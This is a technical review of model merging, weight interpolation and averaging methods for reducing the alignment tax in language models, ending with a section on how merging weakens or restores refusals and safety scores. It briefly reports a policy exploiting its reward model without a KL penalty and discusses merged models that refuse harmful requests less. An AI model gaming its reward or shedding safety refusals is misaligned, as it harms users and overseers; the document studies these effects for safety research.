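Extrapolation with a fifth of the data beat full training. The method's final paper, *Model Extrapolation Expedites Alignment* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2025), reports a similar result with a fifth of the training steps. In related work on CLIP, Ilharco and colleagues had found that a task vector quickly settled into its final direction during fine-tuning. If the direction is right early on, much of the later training only makes the update longer, which multiplication can do with little compute.

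A scale of 26 is less extreme than it sounds because it multiplies a very short vector. If the vector's length grew in proportion to the data, all five extrapolated models would be between 0.6 and 1.3 times as far from the SFT model as the fully trained one is.

### Why the two results differ

The only kind of line both groups tested runs from a base model through its instruction-tuned version, and their findings agree. When Zheng and colleagues extrapolated past the instruction-tuned version of Mistral-7B, the reward fell. They suggest that SFT teaches a model to imitate example answers, which does not directly optimise for human preference, so extending the change need not help.

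The size of the update probably matters too. A base-to-instruct vector usually covers several stages of training, so adding another half of it changes the weights much more than adding half of a DPO update. First-order arguments become less reliable as the weights move further, as Hidekel and Raviv found with CLIP.

Some models may also have less left to gain. Gemma-3-12B's IFEval and MATH scores each rise by less than a point between α = 0.9 and α = 1, so they have nearly levelled off by the released model. Similarly, ExPO raised the fully trained Zephyr model's reward only from 5.66 to 5.81, but raised the reward of the model trained on 20 percent of the data from 4.37 to 6.08.

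Finally, the tests measure different things. ExPO's main gains are in scores from automated judges, which tend to favour long answers. InternLM2-20B's win rate rose by 10.1 points, but by only 2.4 points after correction for length. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that extrapolation can amplify a model's tendency to write long answers along with genuine improvements.

On tests with fixed answers, MMLU scores moved by less than a point in all twelve models, while GSM8K scores rose in six and fell in six. The largest GSM8K gains were about 14 and 16 points, in two Zephyr models that had started below 15 percent. The largest loss was in a Llama-3-8B model, from 67.3 to 59.6 percent. That model also had the highest length-corrected win rate of the twelve, so a better chat score can hide a larger alignment tax.

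ExPO therefore increases the alignment gained from a preference update rather than restoring lost skills. Zheng and colleagues also found that ordinary interpolation between the SFT and preference-trained models usually produced a model with a reward between theirs. This is consistent with the RLHF experiment on OpenLLaMA, where recovering skills lowered the reward somewhat.

### Removing parts of the update

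A task vector for a language model has billions of entries, and many of them may be unnecessary. TIES and DARE, two widely used methods, delete most of the entries before merging, mainly to stop several vectors from interfering with one another.

*TIES-Merging* (2023) trims each vector to its largest entries, for example the three largest of five, then chooses one sign for each position and merges only the entries with that sign.

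| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vector A | 0.9 | −0.1 | 0.5 | −0.6 | 0.1 |
| Vector B | 0.3 | 0.8 | −0.7 | −0.4 | 0.1 |
| A after trimming | 0.9 | 0 | 0.5 | −0.6 | 0 |
| B after trimming | 0 | 0.8 | −0.7 | −0.4 | 0 |
| Chosen sign | + | + | − | − | none |
| TIES result | 0.45 | 0.4 | −0.35 | −0.5 | 0 |
| Plain average | 0.6 | 0.35 | −0.1 | −0.5 | 0.1 |

The third position shows why TIES chooses a sign. The two models' changes have opposite signs there, so a plain average nearly cancels them. TIES picks the negative sign because 0.7 is larger than 0.5, then discards the 0.5. Each result in the table is a sum divided by the number of models. Some implementations divide by the number of surviving entries instead, which would double the first three results.

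DARE, introduced in *Language Models are Super Mario* (2023), sets each entry to zero with probability p and divides the rest by 1 − p. With p = 0.6, the remaining entries are multiplied by 2.5. If only the second and fourth entries of vector A remain, the result is (0, −0.25, 0, −1.5, 0). A single draw can differ greatly from the original, but each entry's average over many draws is unchanged, since 0.4 × 2.5 = 1. A network's outputs depend on sums over many weights, so the random errors partly cancel. *Language Models are Super Mario* reports that with 90 percent of the entries removed, each layer's internal representations kept a similarity above 0.95 to those of the fine-tuned model.

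DARE needs rescaling to approximate the complete update. Without it, dropping 60 percent of the entries would shrink the vector to 40 percent of its size on average, which is a noisy version of interpolation with α = 0.4. Because the rescaled update approximates the complete one, applying DARE to one aligned model at full scale should keep the alignment tax along with the alignment.

### Does pruning beat plain averaging?

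Averaging an aligned model with its own earlier version involves only one task vector. No signs conflict, so TIES only restores the earlier values of the weights that changed least. DARE adds random noise to the update, although there is no other update to interfere with it. Neither method has an obvious advantage here.

Hu and colleagues directly compared SLERP with DARE-TIES, which combines the pruning methods DARE and TIES, by interpolating seven Gemma-3, Qwen2.5 and Llama-3.1 models with each. The two methods' best MMLU-Pro accuracies were within half a point of each other for every model, with DARE-TIES ahead on three models and behind on four. Their calibration was also similar. On hard mathematics, however, DARE-TIES scored 50.6 percent for Gemma-3-12B at α = 0.9, compared with 55.9 percent for linear interpolation. Hu and colleagues did not tune how many entries DARE-TIES drops, so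 a better setting might close that gap.

Pruning can help more when there are several vectors, but recent evidence favours simpler methods there too. In *A Systematic Study of In-the-Wild Model Merging for Large Language Models*, Hitit, Girrbach and Akata (2026) collected twelve public fine-tuned versions of each of four Llama 3 and Qwen3 models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. They merged random subsets of 2 to 10 versions, as well as all twelve, and tested the results on 16 benchmarks. Of six merging methods, only task arithmetic reliably improved on the starting model, and its gains were limited. TIES and the newer methods usually made no notable difference.

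One reason may be that they used TIES cautiously. They kept the largest 10 percent of each vector's entries and added the merged vector at a scale of 0.1, settings that came from a separate search. A model changed so little will behave much like the one it started from. With task arithmetic, they added every vector at full size.

Model Stock, another of the six methods, is closer to the interpolation used for the alignment tax. It averages N fine-tuned models and then interpolates between that average and the starting model, using

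α = N cos θ / [1 + (N − 1) cos θ]

where θ is the average angle between the task vectors, measured separately for each layer. With four models, a cosine of 0.8 gives α = 0.94, and a cosine of 0.1 gives α = 0.31. The more the models disagree, the closer the result stays to the starting model. The formula needs no test data, but it was designed for similar training runs. Hitit and colleagues describe using it on such varied models as a stress test.

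The study's benchmarks measure general ability and were run without chat templates, so they do not show which method best preserves alignment. The results do give less reason to assume that a more elaborate merge will reduce the alignment tax further. In its original evaluation, TIES improved on earlier methods in several settings, but the merged models had been trained for distinct tasks.

### Splitting the instruction data

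Fu, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *Disperse-Then-Merge*, reduce interference by changing how the models are trained. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on about 326,000 instruction examples and found that scores on knowledge and reasoning tests rose and then declined as the amount of data grew. Neither removing low-quality examples nor mixing in an equal amount of pretraining text prevented the decline.

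They suspect that the model increasingly learns quirks of the dataset. To check, they trained on 90% of the data in successive portions and compared the fall in training loss with the fall in loss on the remaining 10%. The ratio of the first to the second rose from about 1 to nearly 20, so late in training the model was mostly learning things that did not carry over to new examples.

Their remedy has three steps:

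1. Split the examples at random into four parts.
2. Fine-tune a separate copy of the base model on each part.
3. Average the four copies equally.

The copies share the ability to follow instructions but pick up different quirks, which averaging dilutes. An ordinary model soup lacks this advantage because its models all learn from the same data and so share their quirks.

| Test | Base | Ordinary SFT | Uniform soup | Disperse-then-merge |
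|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (mathematics) | 13.6 | 18.5 | 19.0 | 20.6 |
| MMLU (knowledge) | 46.0 | 49.7 | 50.2 | 50.4 |
| BBH (reasoning) | 39.4 | 42.8 | 42.9 | 44.5 |
| HumanEval (code) | 12.2 | 17.7 | 14.0 | 18.3 |
| TruthfulQA (avoiding common falsehoods) | 24.9 | 25.8 | 26.0 | 29.1 |
| Mean of all nine tests | 30.1 | 32.9 | 32.6 | 34.5 |

Disperse-then-merge scored highest on eight of the nine tests, against seven alternatives that included replay and two penalties on weight changes. Some differences are tiny, such as its advantage over ordinary SFT on HumanEval, which is one problem out of 164.

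Ordinary SFT beat the base model on all nine tests, so Fu and colleagues are reversing a decline from a peak during training. This is somewhat different from the alignment tax that interpolation addresses, which is a loss of skills the base model had. The difference may also explain why replaying pretraining text did so little. Part of the gain could come from shorter training, since each copy is trained on only a quarter of the data and has less opportunity to learn its quirks.

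### Moving the update to another model

Companies often release a new base model before outsiders have had time to align the old one to their needs. A task vector offers a shortcut. *ParamΔ for Direct Weight Mixing* (2025) adds the old alignment update to the new base model:

θ = θ_new base + (θ_old instruct − θ_old base)

This is the kind of analogy that Ilharco and colleagues tested. The new assistant is to the new base model as the old assistant is to the old base model. Suppose a weight is 1.0 in the old base model, 1.2 in the old assistant and 1.3 in the new base model. ParamΔ gives 1.5, which keeps both the assistant's change of 0.2 and the new base model's change of 0.3. Interpolating between the old assistant and the new base model, which Hu and colleagues mentioned but did not test, could only give values between 1.2 and 1.3, so keeping more of one change would mean losing some of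 the other.

*ParamΔ for Direct Weight Mixing* moves updates between model versions and reports performance comparable to ordinary post-training, without any training. *Efficient Model Development through Fine-tuning Transfer* (Lin, Balasubramanian and colleagues, 2025) does the same and reports that the transferred updates significantly improved the new base model, often bringing it close to the performance of its own fine-tuned version.

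Shadow-FT (2025) starts from a different problem. Someone who wants to specialise an assistant, for example in medicine, would normally train the assistant itself. As Hu and colleagues describe it, Shadow-FT trains the base model instead and then merges the result with the original assistant. If the merge adds the whole specialist update, the formula is

θ = θ_instruct + (θ_specialised base − θ_base)

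These are ParamΔ's terms in a different order, with the specialised model in place of the new base. The two methods therefore produce identical weights from the same three models and should fail in the same cases.

Both depend on an update having much the same effect on a model it was not trained for. If the new base model was trained from scratch, its units will be in a different order, and adding the update to it will probably produce a useless model. Zheng and colleagues saw a related failure when they extrapolated between two Mistral assistants built on different base models and the resulting model collapsed.

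Even when models share an ancestor, the amount of extra training may be a poor guide to how easily a new base model can be aligned this way. In Hidekel and Raviv's experiments, slopes measured at the original pretrained model gave poor forecasts for a fine-tuned one. Distance alone did not explain this, because slopes measured equally far away in a random direction still gave forecasts with a similarity of 0.945 to the true effect. The direction in which a model has moved can therefore matter much more than the distance. A new base model trained heavily on particular languages, the case the WIDEN method (2024) addresses, may be harder to align than one trained on more of the same kind of text.

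A transferred update may also carry over its alignment tax. The obvious way to limit the tax is to add the update at a scale below 1, which would also keep the new base model's own improvements.

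## Averaging weights during alignment training

Some methods average the weights while training is still running, so that later steps start from the averaged weights or stay close to them. These methods are meant to keep more of the reward than a single average of two finished models does, while losing no more of the old skills.

### Moving averages and resets

The simplest version is the exponential moving average (EMA) from the CLIP experiments. In RLHF, the average m starts at the SFT weights θ₀, and each step updates it with the current weights θ:

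m ← dm + (1 − d)θ

On its own, the average does not affect training, and Lin and colleagues found it less effective than interpolation.

Elastic Reset, a 2023 method for RLHF, feeds the average back into training. Every n steps it makes two replacements:

θ ← m, then m ← θ₀

Suppose a weight starts at 1.0, training has moved it to 2.0, and its running average is 1.6. The reset puts the weight at 1.6 and the average back at 1.0, and training continues.

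The second replacement stops the SFT model's share of the average from shrinking towards zero. With d = 0.99 and a reset every 100 steps, the SFT weights still make up 37 percent of the average at each reset. "Language Model Alignment with Elastic Reset" evaluates the method by how much reward it gains for a given drift from the starting model, and reports higher reward with less drift.

### WARP

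At Google DeepMind, Ramé, Ferret and colleagues (2024), in *WARP*, combined a moving average with two other kinds of averaging. (Ramé also led the work on rewarded soups.) Each round has three stages:

1. Train several copies of the starting model with reinforcement learning, each with a KL penalty tied to its own moving average.
2. Merge the copies with SLERP.
3. Interpolate the merged model back towards the starting weights.

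The result becomes the starting model for the next round.

They plot reward against KL, which is the average of log[π(y|x)/π_SFT(y|x)] over the trained model's answers. An answer that is ten times as probable as it was under the SFT model contributes 2.3. A better method gives more reward at the same KL. They use KL as a measure of forgetting, but like the KL penalty, it is computed only on the prompts used, which here are conversations.

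The first stage changes what the KL penalty compares the model with. An approximation in *EMA Policy Gradient* (2026), which also uses a moving anchor, helps to explain the effect. For small changes, the gradient of the KL term is about

F(θ − θ_anchor)

where the matrix F measures how strongly the outputs respond to each weight. The penalty thus acts like a spring attached to the anchor. If the anchor is the SFT model, the spring stretches as training proceeds. A moving average follows the model instead. With d = 0.99 and weights that move at a steady speed, it trails by 99 steps, so the penalty limits how fast the model moves more than how far.

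Ramé and colleagues tested this on Google's Gemma 7B, using REINFORCE. With the SFT model as the anchor, reward levelled off at −0.62 for a penalty strength of 0.1 and at −0.46 for 0.01. With no penalty, the model exploited the reward model, and its KL reached 200 within about 1,000 steps. The moving anchor gave a better curve overall, although the SFT anchor with the weaker penalty matched it at low KL. (This test used d = 0.9, while the default elsewhere was 0.99.)

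In the second stage, the copies differ only in the order of their prompts. SLERP combines the runs' changes to the starting weights, layer by layer, instead of the full weights. SLERP and linear averaging give different results here because the changes are almost at right angles, whereas the models' full weights are nearly parallel. With equal shares, SLERP multiplies each change by about 0.71 and linear averaging multiplies it by 0.5, so the SLERP update is about 1.41 times as long.

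The arithmetic for model soups suggests why this might help. A linear average only reduces the noise, whereas SLERP enlarges the runs' shared change by a factor of 1.41 and leaves the noise about as large as in one run. Consistent with this, SLERP raised the reward above that of either run and slightly raised the KL, while linear averaging lowered the KL and affected the reward less.

The third stage is ordinary interpolation, usually with α = 0.3 between rounds. Its curves of reward against KL lay above those of the training runs, and merging up to five runs improved them further. Longer training helped even at low KL if α was smaller afterwards. The choice of SLERP may matter less after this stage because, if the angle is 90 degrees in every layer, SLERP with α = 0.3 gives the same weights as a linear average with α = 0.42.

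### The Gemma results

Ramé and colleagues ran five rounds with two copies in each. They compared answers side by side and scored an answer 0.5 if it was slightly better, 1 if it was better and 1.5 if it was much better, with negative scores for worse answers and 0 for ties.

| Model | Against Mistral 7B v2 | Against Mixtral 8x7B |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B 1.1, as released | 0.16 | 0.08 |
| One run with a moving anchor | 0.16 | 0.07 |
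| WARP, round 1 | 0.23 | 0.13 |
| WARP, round 3 | 0.26 | 0.18 |
| WARP, round 5 | 0.24 | 0.17 |

The rise from 0.07 to 0.18 against Mixtral amounts to a net 22 more "slightly better" verdicts per 100 prompts. Improvement stopped after the third round.

The third-round model also beat the released Gemma 7B 1.1 on all six standard tests, scoring 66.8 percent against 55.6 on GSM8K, 45.4 against 39.0 on MBPP and 57.6 against 56.4 on MMLU. Ramé and colleagues report no scores for the SFT model or for an ordinary RLHF run with the same data and reward model, so it is unclear how much skill RLHF had removed or how much averaging restored. They also do not name any released model that was trained with WARP.

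*From Production Traffic to Post-Training* (2026) describes a corporate system that resembles the second stage alone. Its developers ran GRPO three times from one SFT model, with separate rewards for instruction following, function calling and general requests, and merged the resulting models with SLERP. In early trials, training on all the rewards together had consistently weakened instruction following.

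### Other interpolated references

The anchor in the KL penalty can also be an average of other models. *Model Soup for Better RLHF* (Chegini, 2024) used such an average, called a model soup, as the reference for PPO and reported better results than ordinary PPO on Llama-7B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-2B. Using a soup as the reference lets the model move further from its starting point without making training unstable.

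*TPMM-DPO* (2026) repeats DPO over several rounds, using a weighted average of the models from all earlier rounds as the reference model for the next. It learns the mixing weights from preference pairs, which favours the models that best fit those preferences. As with HMA, the objective does not measure the skills the model had before alignment, so the mixing weights may give the SFT model little influence.

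He, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Stable Optimization and Reference Regularization in RLHF*, interpolate probabilities instead of weights. They penalise distance from both the starting model π₀ and the current model π_t, the one that produced the latest batch of answers. With α as the current model's share, the two penalties add up to

(1 − α) log(π/π₀) + α log(π/π_t) = log π − log(π₀^(1−α) π_t^α)

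so they act as one penalty towards a reference proportional to π₀^(1−α) π_t^α. If there are two possible answers, and the models give the first 50 and 90 percent, the halfway reference gives it 75 percent.

On 1,000 helpfulness prompts, PPO with this double penalty beat the starting model 88.4 percent of the time, compared with 80.9 percent for ordinary PPO. It beat ordinary PPO directly 58.5 percent of the time. This shows that a less restrictive reference can raise reward, but the comparison does not test whether the model kept its other skills.

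### Merging at every step

*Online Merging Optimizers for Boosting Rewards and Mitigating Tax in Alignment*, by the Qwen team at Alibaba, builds merging into the optimizer. The optimizer normally changes the weights by some Δ at each step. Averaging the updated model with the SFT model, with a small share a for the latter, would give

θ ← θ + (1 − a)Δ + a(θ_SFT − θ)

The team found merging of this kind unstable and simplified it to

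θ ← θ + (1 − a)F(Δ) + aF(τ), where τ = θ_SFT − θ_base

F keeps only some entries. OnDARE keeps random entries and, unlike ordinary DARE, does not rescale them. OnTIES keeps the largest entries and, where the two terms have opposite signs, uses only the larger term. Training stayed stable even when the optimizer discarded 99.95 percent of each step.

With this simplification, OnDARE and OnTIES repeatedly add a little more of the SFT update to the model instead of averaging the model with its SFT version. Suppose a weight is 1.0 in the base model, 1.4 in the SFT model and 1.6 at the current step. The first rule pulls the weight back towards 1.4, while the second adds a × 0.4, which pushes it further away.

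Qwen1.5-1.8B reached its best benchmark mean, 41.8, at a = 5 × 10⁻⁷, where 1,000 steps add at most 0.05 percent of the SFT update. Much larger values of a ruined the model, while values below that setting raised its MT-Bench score but lowered the benchmark mean to as little as 39.2. ChildTuning, a related method that drops parts of the gradient and adds nothing from the SFT update, scored 42.1 in the main comparison, so it is unclear how much the additions contribute.

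### Does it beat one average at the end?

The Qwen team trained three models with DPO and compared its own optimizers with AdamW, the standard optimizer. Each cell shows the change in score relative to AdamW on the average of seven skill categories, on MT-Bench, and on length-corrected AlpacaEval.

| Method | Qwen1.5-1.8B | Qwen1.5-7B | Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| KL penalty | +0.4 / 0.00 / +0.02 | +0.1 / −0.23 / +0.08 | +1.0 / +0.08 / −1.02 |
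| Moving average | 0.0 / +0.09 / −0.10 | −0.2 / −0.32 / +1.24 | +0.3 / +0.18 / +0.34 |
| LoRA | −0.1 / −0.07 / −0.23 | +0.2 / −0.14 / −0.33 | +0.6 / +0.07 / −0.16 |
| Linear average at the end | +0.2 / −0.03 / −0.96 | −0.2 / −0.28 / −1.65 | −1.2 / +0.11 / +0.02 |
| DARE at the end | +0.2 / +0.09 / −0.72 | +0.2 / −0.13 / −1.59 | +0.5 / +0.14 / +0.18 |
| TIES at the end | −0.1 / −0.10 / −0.41 | +0.6 / −0.21 / −1.35 | 0.0 / +0.01 / +0.21 |
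| OnTIES | +0.3 / +0.15 / +0.12 | +0.5 / −0.08 / +0.91 | 0.0 / +0.16 / +0.84 |
| OnDARE | +0.5 / +0.24 / +0.05 | +1.1 / +0.12 / +0.28 | +1.3 / +0.19 / +1.57 |

OnDARE beat all three end-of-training merges on every measure here. But its gain on Llama came almost entirely from an agent test and a test of whether answers slip into another language. Its mean change across the other five categories (mathematics, code, instruction following, reading and knowledge) was about zero. It also scored below the moving average on AlpacaEval for Qwen1.5-7B. When the team replaced DPO with IPO, a related preference loss, AdamW had the highest benchmark mean at 58.1, compared with 57.3 for OnTIES and 57.0 for OnDARE.

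A larger problem is that there was little alignment tax to recover. DPO with AdamW left the benchmark mean unchanged on the smallest model and raised it on the other two. Only four category scores fell by 0.9 points or more, and these are the most relevant to lost skills:

| Category and model | SFT | DPO | Linear average | DARE at the end | OnDARE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, 1.8B | 52.2 | 50.8 | 50.5 | 49.6 | 55.7 |
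| Agent test, 1.8B | 70.8 | 67.5 | 70.5 | 73.1 | 65.8 |
| Code, 7B | 23.0 | 22.1 | 24.0 | 23.3 | 22.9 |
| Staying in one language, 7B | 75.0 | 71.7 | 72.5 | 77.0 | 75.8 |

Applying DARE once at the end of training did better than OnDARE in three of the four cases, though some of the differences were small. The evidence so far suggests that merging during training keeps more reward, but a single merge at the end may recover lost skills just as well.

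The team's own test of timing supports this. They merged every K steps instead of every step, with K from 5 to 200. MT-Bench scores fell clearly as K grew, while the benchmark mean fell less. They conclude that frequent merging matters more for reward than for forgetting. But if the merging weight stayed the same, longer gaps also meant less merging in total, so frequency may not explain the whole drop.

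WARP also doesn't show whether averaging during training works better than averaging once at the end. Its later rounds outperformed the first, which is close to averaging once at the end, but they also involved more training.

### Memory, runs and tuning

| Method | Training runs | Extra weights in memory | Settings that need a new run |
|---|---|---|---|
| One average at the end | 1 | None | None |
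| Elastic Reset | 1 | Running average and starting weights | d and the reset interval |
| WARP | 2 per round for Gemma | A running average per run, in place of the usual SFT anchor | d, penalty strength, number of runs and rounds, α between rounds |
| OnDARE and OnTIES | 1 | SFT task vector | a and the share of entries kept |

The third-round Gemma model took 46,000 training steps across its six runs, about five times as many as one 9,000-step run, though the two runs in each round can proceed in parallel. For an 8-billion-parameter model stored in 16 bits, a task vector takes up about 16 gigabytes. OnDARE and OnTIES do not work with LoRA unless the SFT stage also used LoRA.

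Online merging can make training less sensitive to the KL strength β. With β = 0.001, AdamW's MT-Bench score on Qwen1.5-7B fell to 6.25, below the SFT model's 6.97, while OnTIES stayed above 6.9.

### Merging between rounds of continual fine-tuning

WARP's third stage also works when each round trains on different data. *Task Vector Descent* (Baumann, Hübotter et al., 2026) trains on one domain or task at a time, then keeps only a share α of the resulting weight change. It also scales the optimizer's stored averages by α, so momentum does not carry the full change into the next round.

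This differs from training with a lower learning rate. Let η be the learning rate, g₁ and g₂ the gradients of the first two batches at the starting weights, and H₂ the second batch's matrix of second derivatives. After two steps of plain gradient descent, the two methods change the weights by

- keeping part of the change: −αη(g₁ + g₂) + αη²H₂g₁
- lowering the learning rate to αη: −αη(g₁ + g₂) + α²η²H₂g₁

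The first terms are the same. The second term reflects how the first step changes the gradient at the second step. With α = 0.5, keeping part of the change preserves half of this term, while lowering the learning rate preserves only a quarter.

Baumann and colleagues found that keeping only part of the weight change (an α between 0 and 1) often gave better average performance across all the tasks than keeping all of it, especially after long rounds of training on one kind of data. This held for continued pretraining, SFT, GRPO and adaptation to users' style preferences. In continued pretraining, partial merging also beat training with a correspondingly lower learning rate. The models were small, from 124 million to 4 billion parameters.

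Their main comparison is with keeping every change in full, so it does not show that several merges work better than one. In the CLIP patching experiments, a single merge worked better when all the data were available. Repeated merging is more useful when the data arrive over time and the model has to keep working between rounds.

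## What weight interpolation does to safety behaviour

Alignment training also teaches a model to refuse dangerous requests and avoid abusive language. Averaging an instruction-tuned model's weights with those of its base model scales back the whole alignment update, so it can weaken these behaviours while it recovers lost skills. When a safe assistant has been further trained for a specialised task, averaging the specialised model with the original assistant instead moves the weights back towards the safety-trained ones.

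### Why other scores can miss the loss

Most studies of interpolation measure reward or instruction following, and neither shows whether a model still refuses harmful requests. Suppose 5 percent of the test prompts are harmful, and averaging makes the model comply with all of them, lowering the reward on each by 4 points. The mean reward falls by only 0.2 points, and slightly better answers to the other prompts would offset that drop.

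Instruction following can also stay the same while safety gets much worse, because complying with a dangerous request is a way of following instructions. In the *SafeMERGE* experiments, fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on grade-school mathematics changed its IFEval score from 78.3 to 78.1 percent and its MMLU score from 63.1 to 62.8. The share of harmful answers on DirectHarm, a set of dangerous requests, rose from 11.3 to 28.3 percent.

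### Toxicity between base and instruction-tuned weights

Hu and colleagues tested averages of base and instruction-tuned models on two safety benchmarks. ToxiGen consists of machine-written statements, many of them subtly hateful, and a higher score indicates a safer model. WMDP consists of multiple-choice questions about hazardous knowledge, such as knowledge relevant to biological weapons, and a lower score indicates a safer model.

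| α | Gemma-3-12B, ToxiGen | Gemma-3-12B, WMDP | Qwen2.5-7B, ToxiGen | Qwen2.5-7B, WMDP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (base) | 43.2 | 56.2 | 60.3 | 60.8 |
| 0.2 | 43.2 | 58.0 | 58.6 | 60.7 |
| 0.4 | 43.3 | 58.6 | 57.8 | 61.5 |
| 0.6 | 45.9 | 58.7 | 58.2 | 62.3 |
| 0.7 | 54.6 | 58.5 | 58.3 | 62.5 |
| 0.8 | 58.1 | 58.8 | 58.0 | 62.2 |
| 0.9 | 58.2 | 58.3 | 58.1 | 62.1 |
| 1 (instruction-tuned) | 86.4 | 56.4 | 82.8 | 58.4 |

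At α = 0.9, Gemma lost 28.2 of the 43.2 points that instruction tuning had added on ToxiGen, and Qwen lost its entire gain. Switching randomly between the two Gemma models, using the instruction-tuned one 90% of the time, would have scored 82.1. Gemma kept almost all of its instruction following and mathematics ability at α = 0.9, so that ratio looked like a good compromise on the other tests.

Hu and colleagues did not test any value of α between 0.9 and 1, so it is unclear how suddenly the score falls. Part of the drop could come from a difference in how they ran the released and merged models. A test at α = 0.99 would help check this.

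The meaning of the ToxiGen score is also unclear. Hu and colleagues describe it as a test of toxic generation, but the dataset's creators designed it for detecting hate speech. The evaluation library Hu and colleagues used includes a version in which the model answers yes or no to whether each statement is hateful. If they ran that version, a lower score means the model recognises hate speech less well, not that it writes more of it. Gemma's scores fit this reading. They stay at 43.2 or 43.3 from the base model to α = 0.5, while IFEval more than doubles. The ToxiGen scores would stay this flat if these models gave the same answer to almost every statement.

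WMDP measures what a model knows, not whether it will share it. Its nearly flat scores are therefore compatible with any loss of refusals.

### Is the base model a safety floor?

Hu and colleagues call the base model a "Safety Floor". They argue that any average of a base model and its instruction-tuned version is at least as safe as the base model, which anyone can already download.

Their results for Qwen don't support this. All nine averaged models score below the base model on ToxiGen, by 1.0 to 2.5 points. The six with α of 0.4 or higher also score above the base model on WMDP, by 0.7 to 1.7 points.

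These differences are small, and Hu and colleagues give no error bars, but we can roughly estimate the standard error. If two models answer the same N questions, and exactly one of them is right on a share d of the questions, the standard error of the difference between their scores is about √(d/N). WMDP has about 3,700 questions, so if d is between 10 and 20 percent, the standard error is 0.5 to 0.7 points. A difference of 1.7 points is therefore probably more than noise.

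The ToxiGen result is less certain. With 1,000 statements and the same range for d, the standard error would be 1.0 to 1.4 points, and the 2.5-point difference is the largest of nine. All nine differences are in the same direction, which is suggestive, but neighbouring averages have similar weights and are tested on the same statements, so the nine comparisons are far from independent.

The rise on WMDP may have the same cause as the peak in accuracy on MMLU-Pro. Both are multiple-choice tests of knowledge, and every average of the Gemma models also scored above both endpoints on WMDP. If averaging makes a model better at answering difficult questions, it will also make it better at answering some dangerous ones.

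A bigger problem with the argument is that it treats safety as a single quantity. A base model may have hazardous knowledge but answer requests unreliably. An averaged model that follows instructions well and refuses less than the instruction-tuned model could be more useful to someone with bad intentions than either endpoint. Neither ToxiGen nor WMDP tests for this combination. The floor also offers little reassurance to ordinary users of an assistant, who would be switching from the instruction-tuned model, not the base model.

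An SFT model may already refuse many harmful requests, so interpolating an RLHF model back towards it could reduce safety less. Lin and colleagues measured reward between those two models, but reward isn't enough to determine how much safety is lost.

### Merging several models

*Model Merging and Safety Alignment: One Bad Model Spoils the Bunch* (Hammoud et al., 2024) showed that a merge of several models can become unsafe even if most of them are safe. This may be partly because averaging weakens the safety update. If three of four models share the update and the fourth lacks it, an equal average keeps only three-quarters of it.

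Merging can also preserve refusal while another behaviour is lost. In *Asymmetric Collapse in Model Merging*, Choudhary, Fonseca and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned two copies of the instruction-tuned Gemma-3-1B, one to grade the harmfulness of medical prompts on a four-level scale and the other to refuse jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards. They then merged the copies in equal shares. All values are percentages.

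| Model | Correct harm grades | Jailbreaks refused | Harmless prompts not refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.3 | 28.7 | 92.9 |
| Grading model | 77.0 | 0.8 | 100.0 |
| Refusal model | 0.8 | 88.0 | 73.8 |
| Linear average | 12.7 | 81.1 | 81.0 |
| SLERP | 12.9 | 81.2 | 80.5 |
| TIES | 0.6 | 82.2 | 74.3 |
| DARE-TIES | 0.8 | 85.3 | 72.9 |

The linear average contains half of the refusal update but keeps 88 percent of the gain in refusals, a very different result from the ToxiGen sweep. The amount of training may be one reason. The refusal model learned from about 262,000 examples and the grading model from 9,000, and the refusal update was four to five times as large as the grading update in every layer. The two updates were almost at right angles, so they did not simply cancel each other out.

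Choudhary and colleagues then retrained the refusal model on 9,000 examples, the same number used for the grading model. The linear average now refused 58.8 percent of jailbreaks, but its grading accuracy was still 10.5 percent, so the amount of data does not fully explain the low grading accuracy. With DARE-TIES, grading accuracy rose to 20.0 percent and refusals fell to 29.2 percent.

They conclude that refusal overwrites the recognition of harm. However, random guessing among four equally common grades would score 25 percent, so the merged models probably often failed to give a grade. The models may have lost the tendency to give grades rather than the ability to recognise harm.

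The merged models refused 19 to 27 percent of harmless prompts, compared with 7 percent for the starting model (last column of the table). Refusals of harmful prompts are therefore not enough to judge a merge.

### Averaging with a safe model

Fine-tuning a safe assistant for a new task often weakens its refusals, even when the training data contain nothing harmful. The earlier model has the stronger refusals, so interpolating back towards its weights can restore safety.

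Farn, Su and colleagues (2024) tested averaging the weights from before and after fine-tuning in *Safeguard Fine-Tuned LLMs Through Pre- and Post-Tuning Model Merging*. They used Llama 3, Gemma 2 and Qwen2.5 models fine-tuned for reasoning, medical advice, code and tool use. Averaging often brought the rate of harmful answers close to the original assistant's while keeping or improving the new skill. Dropout and weight decay, two standard ways of restraining training, helped much less.

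Averaging also restored much of the instruction following that Llama-3-8B had lost during fine-tuning. The method needs no safety data, since Farn and colleagues chose α by performance on held-out examples of the new task. But they tested only direct harmful requests, so their results don't show whether averaging restores resistance to jailbreaks.

Other methods add a separate safety update. *Combining Domain and Alignment Vectors Provides Better Knowledge-Safety Trade-offs in LLMs* (2025) interpolates the updates from domain training and alignment. It reports substantially better safety and little or no loss of domain skill for Llama 3 models specialised in medicine and finance.

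*Language Models are Homer Simpson!* (2024) introduced RESTA, which estimates a safety update by comparing an aligned model with a deliberately unsafe version of it:

θ = θ_specialised + s(θ_aligned − θ_unsafe)

The coefficient s sets the strength of the correction. For Llama 2 models, RESTA reduced unsafe answers from 22.16 to 4.34 percent after full fine-tuning, and from 33.57 to 12.17 percent after fine-tuning with methods such as LoRA that train few parameters. The paper reports little or no loss in performance.

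### The cost to the new skill

*SafeMERGE* reports less favourable results for RESTA. It compares RESTA with several other methods, including SafeInstruct, which mixes safety examples into the fine-tuning data, and a whole-model average like Farn and colleagues'. Each cell in the table gives the score on the new task, then the share of harmful answers on DirectHarm, both in percent. The task is medical questions (PubMedQA) for Llama 2 and grade-school mathematics (GSM8K) for the other models.

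| Method | Llama-2-7B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2-7B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original assistant | 55.2 / 5.0 | 73.8 / 11.3 | 58.4 / 18.2 | 54.6 / 14.2 |
| Fine-tuned | 72.6 / 12.5 | 78.2 / 28.3 | 70.1 / 25.3 | 77.0 / 22.1 |
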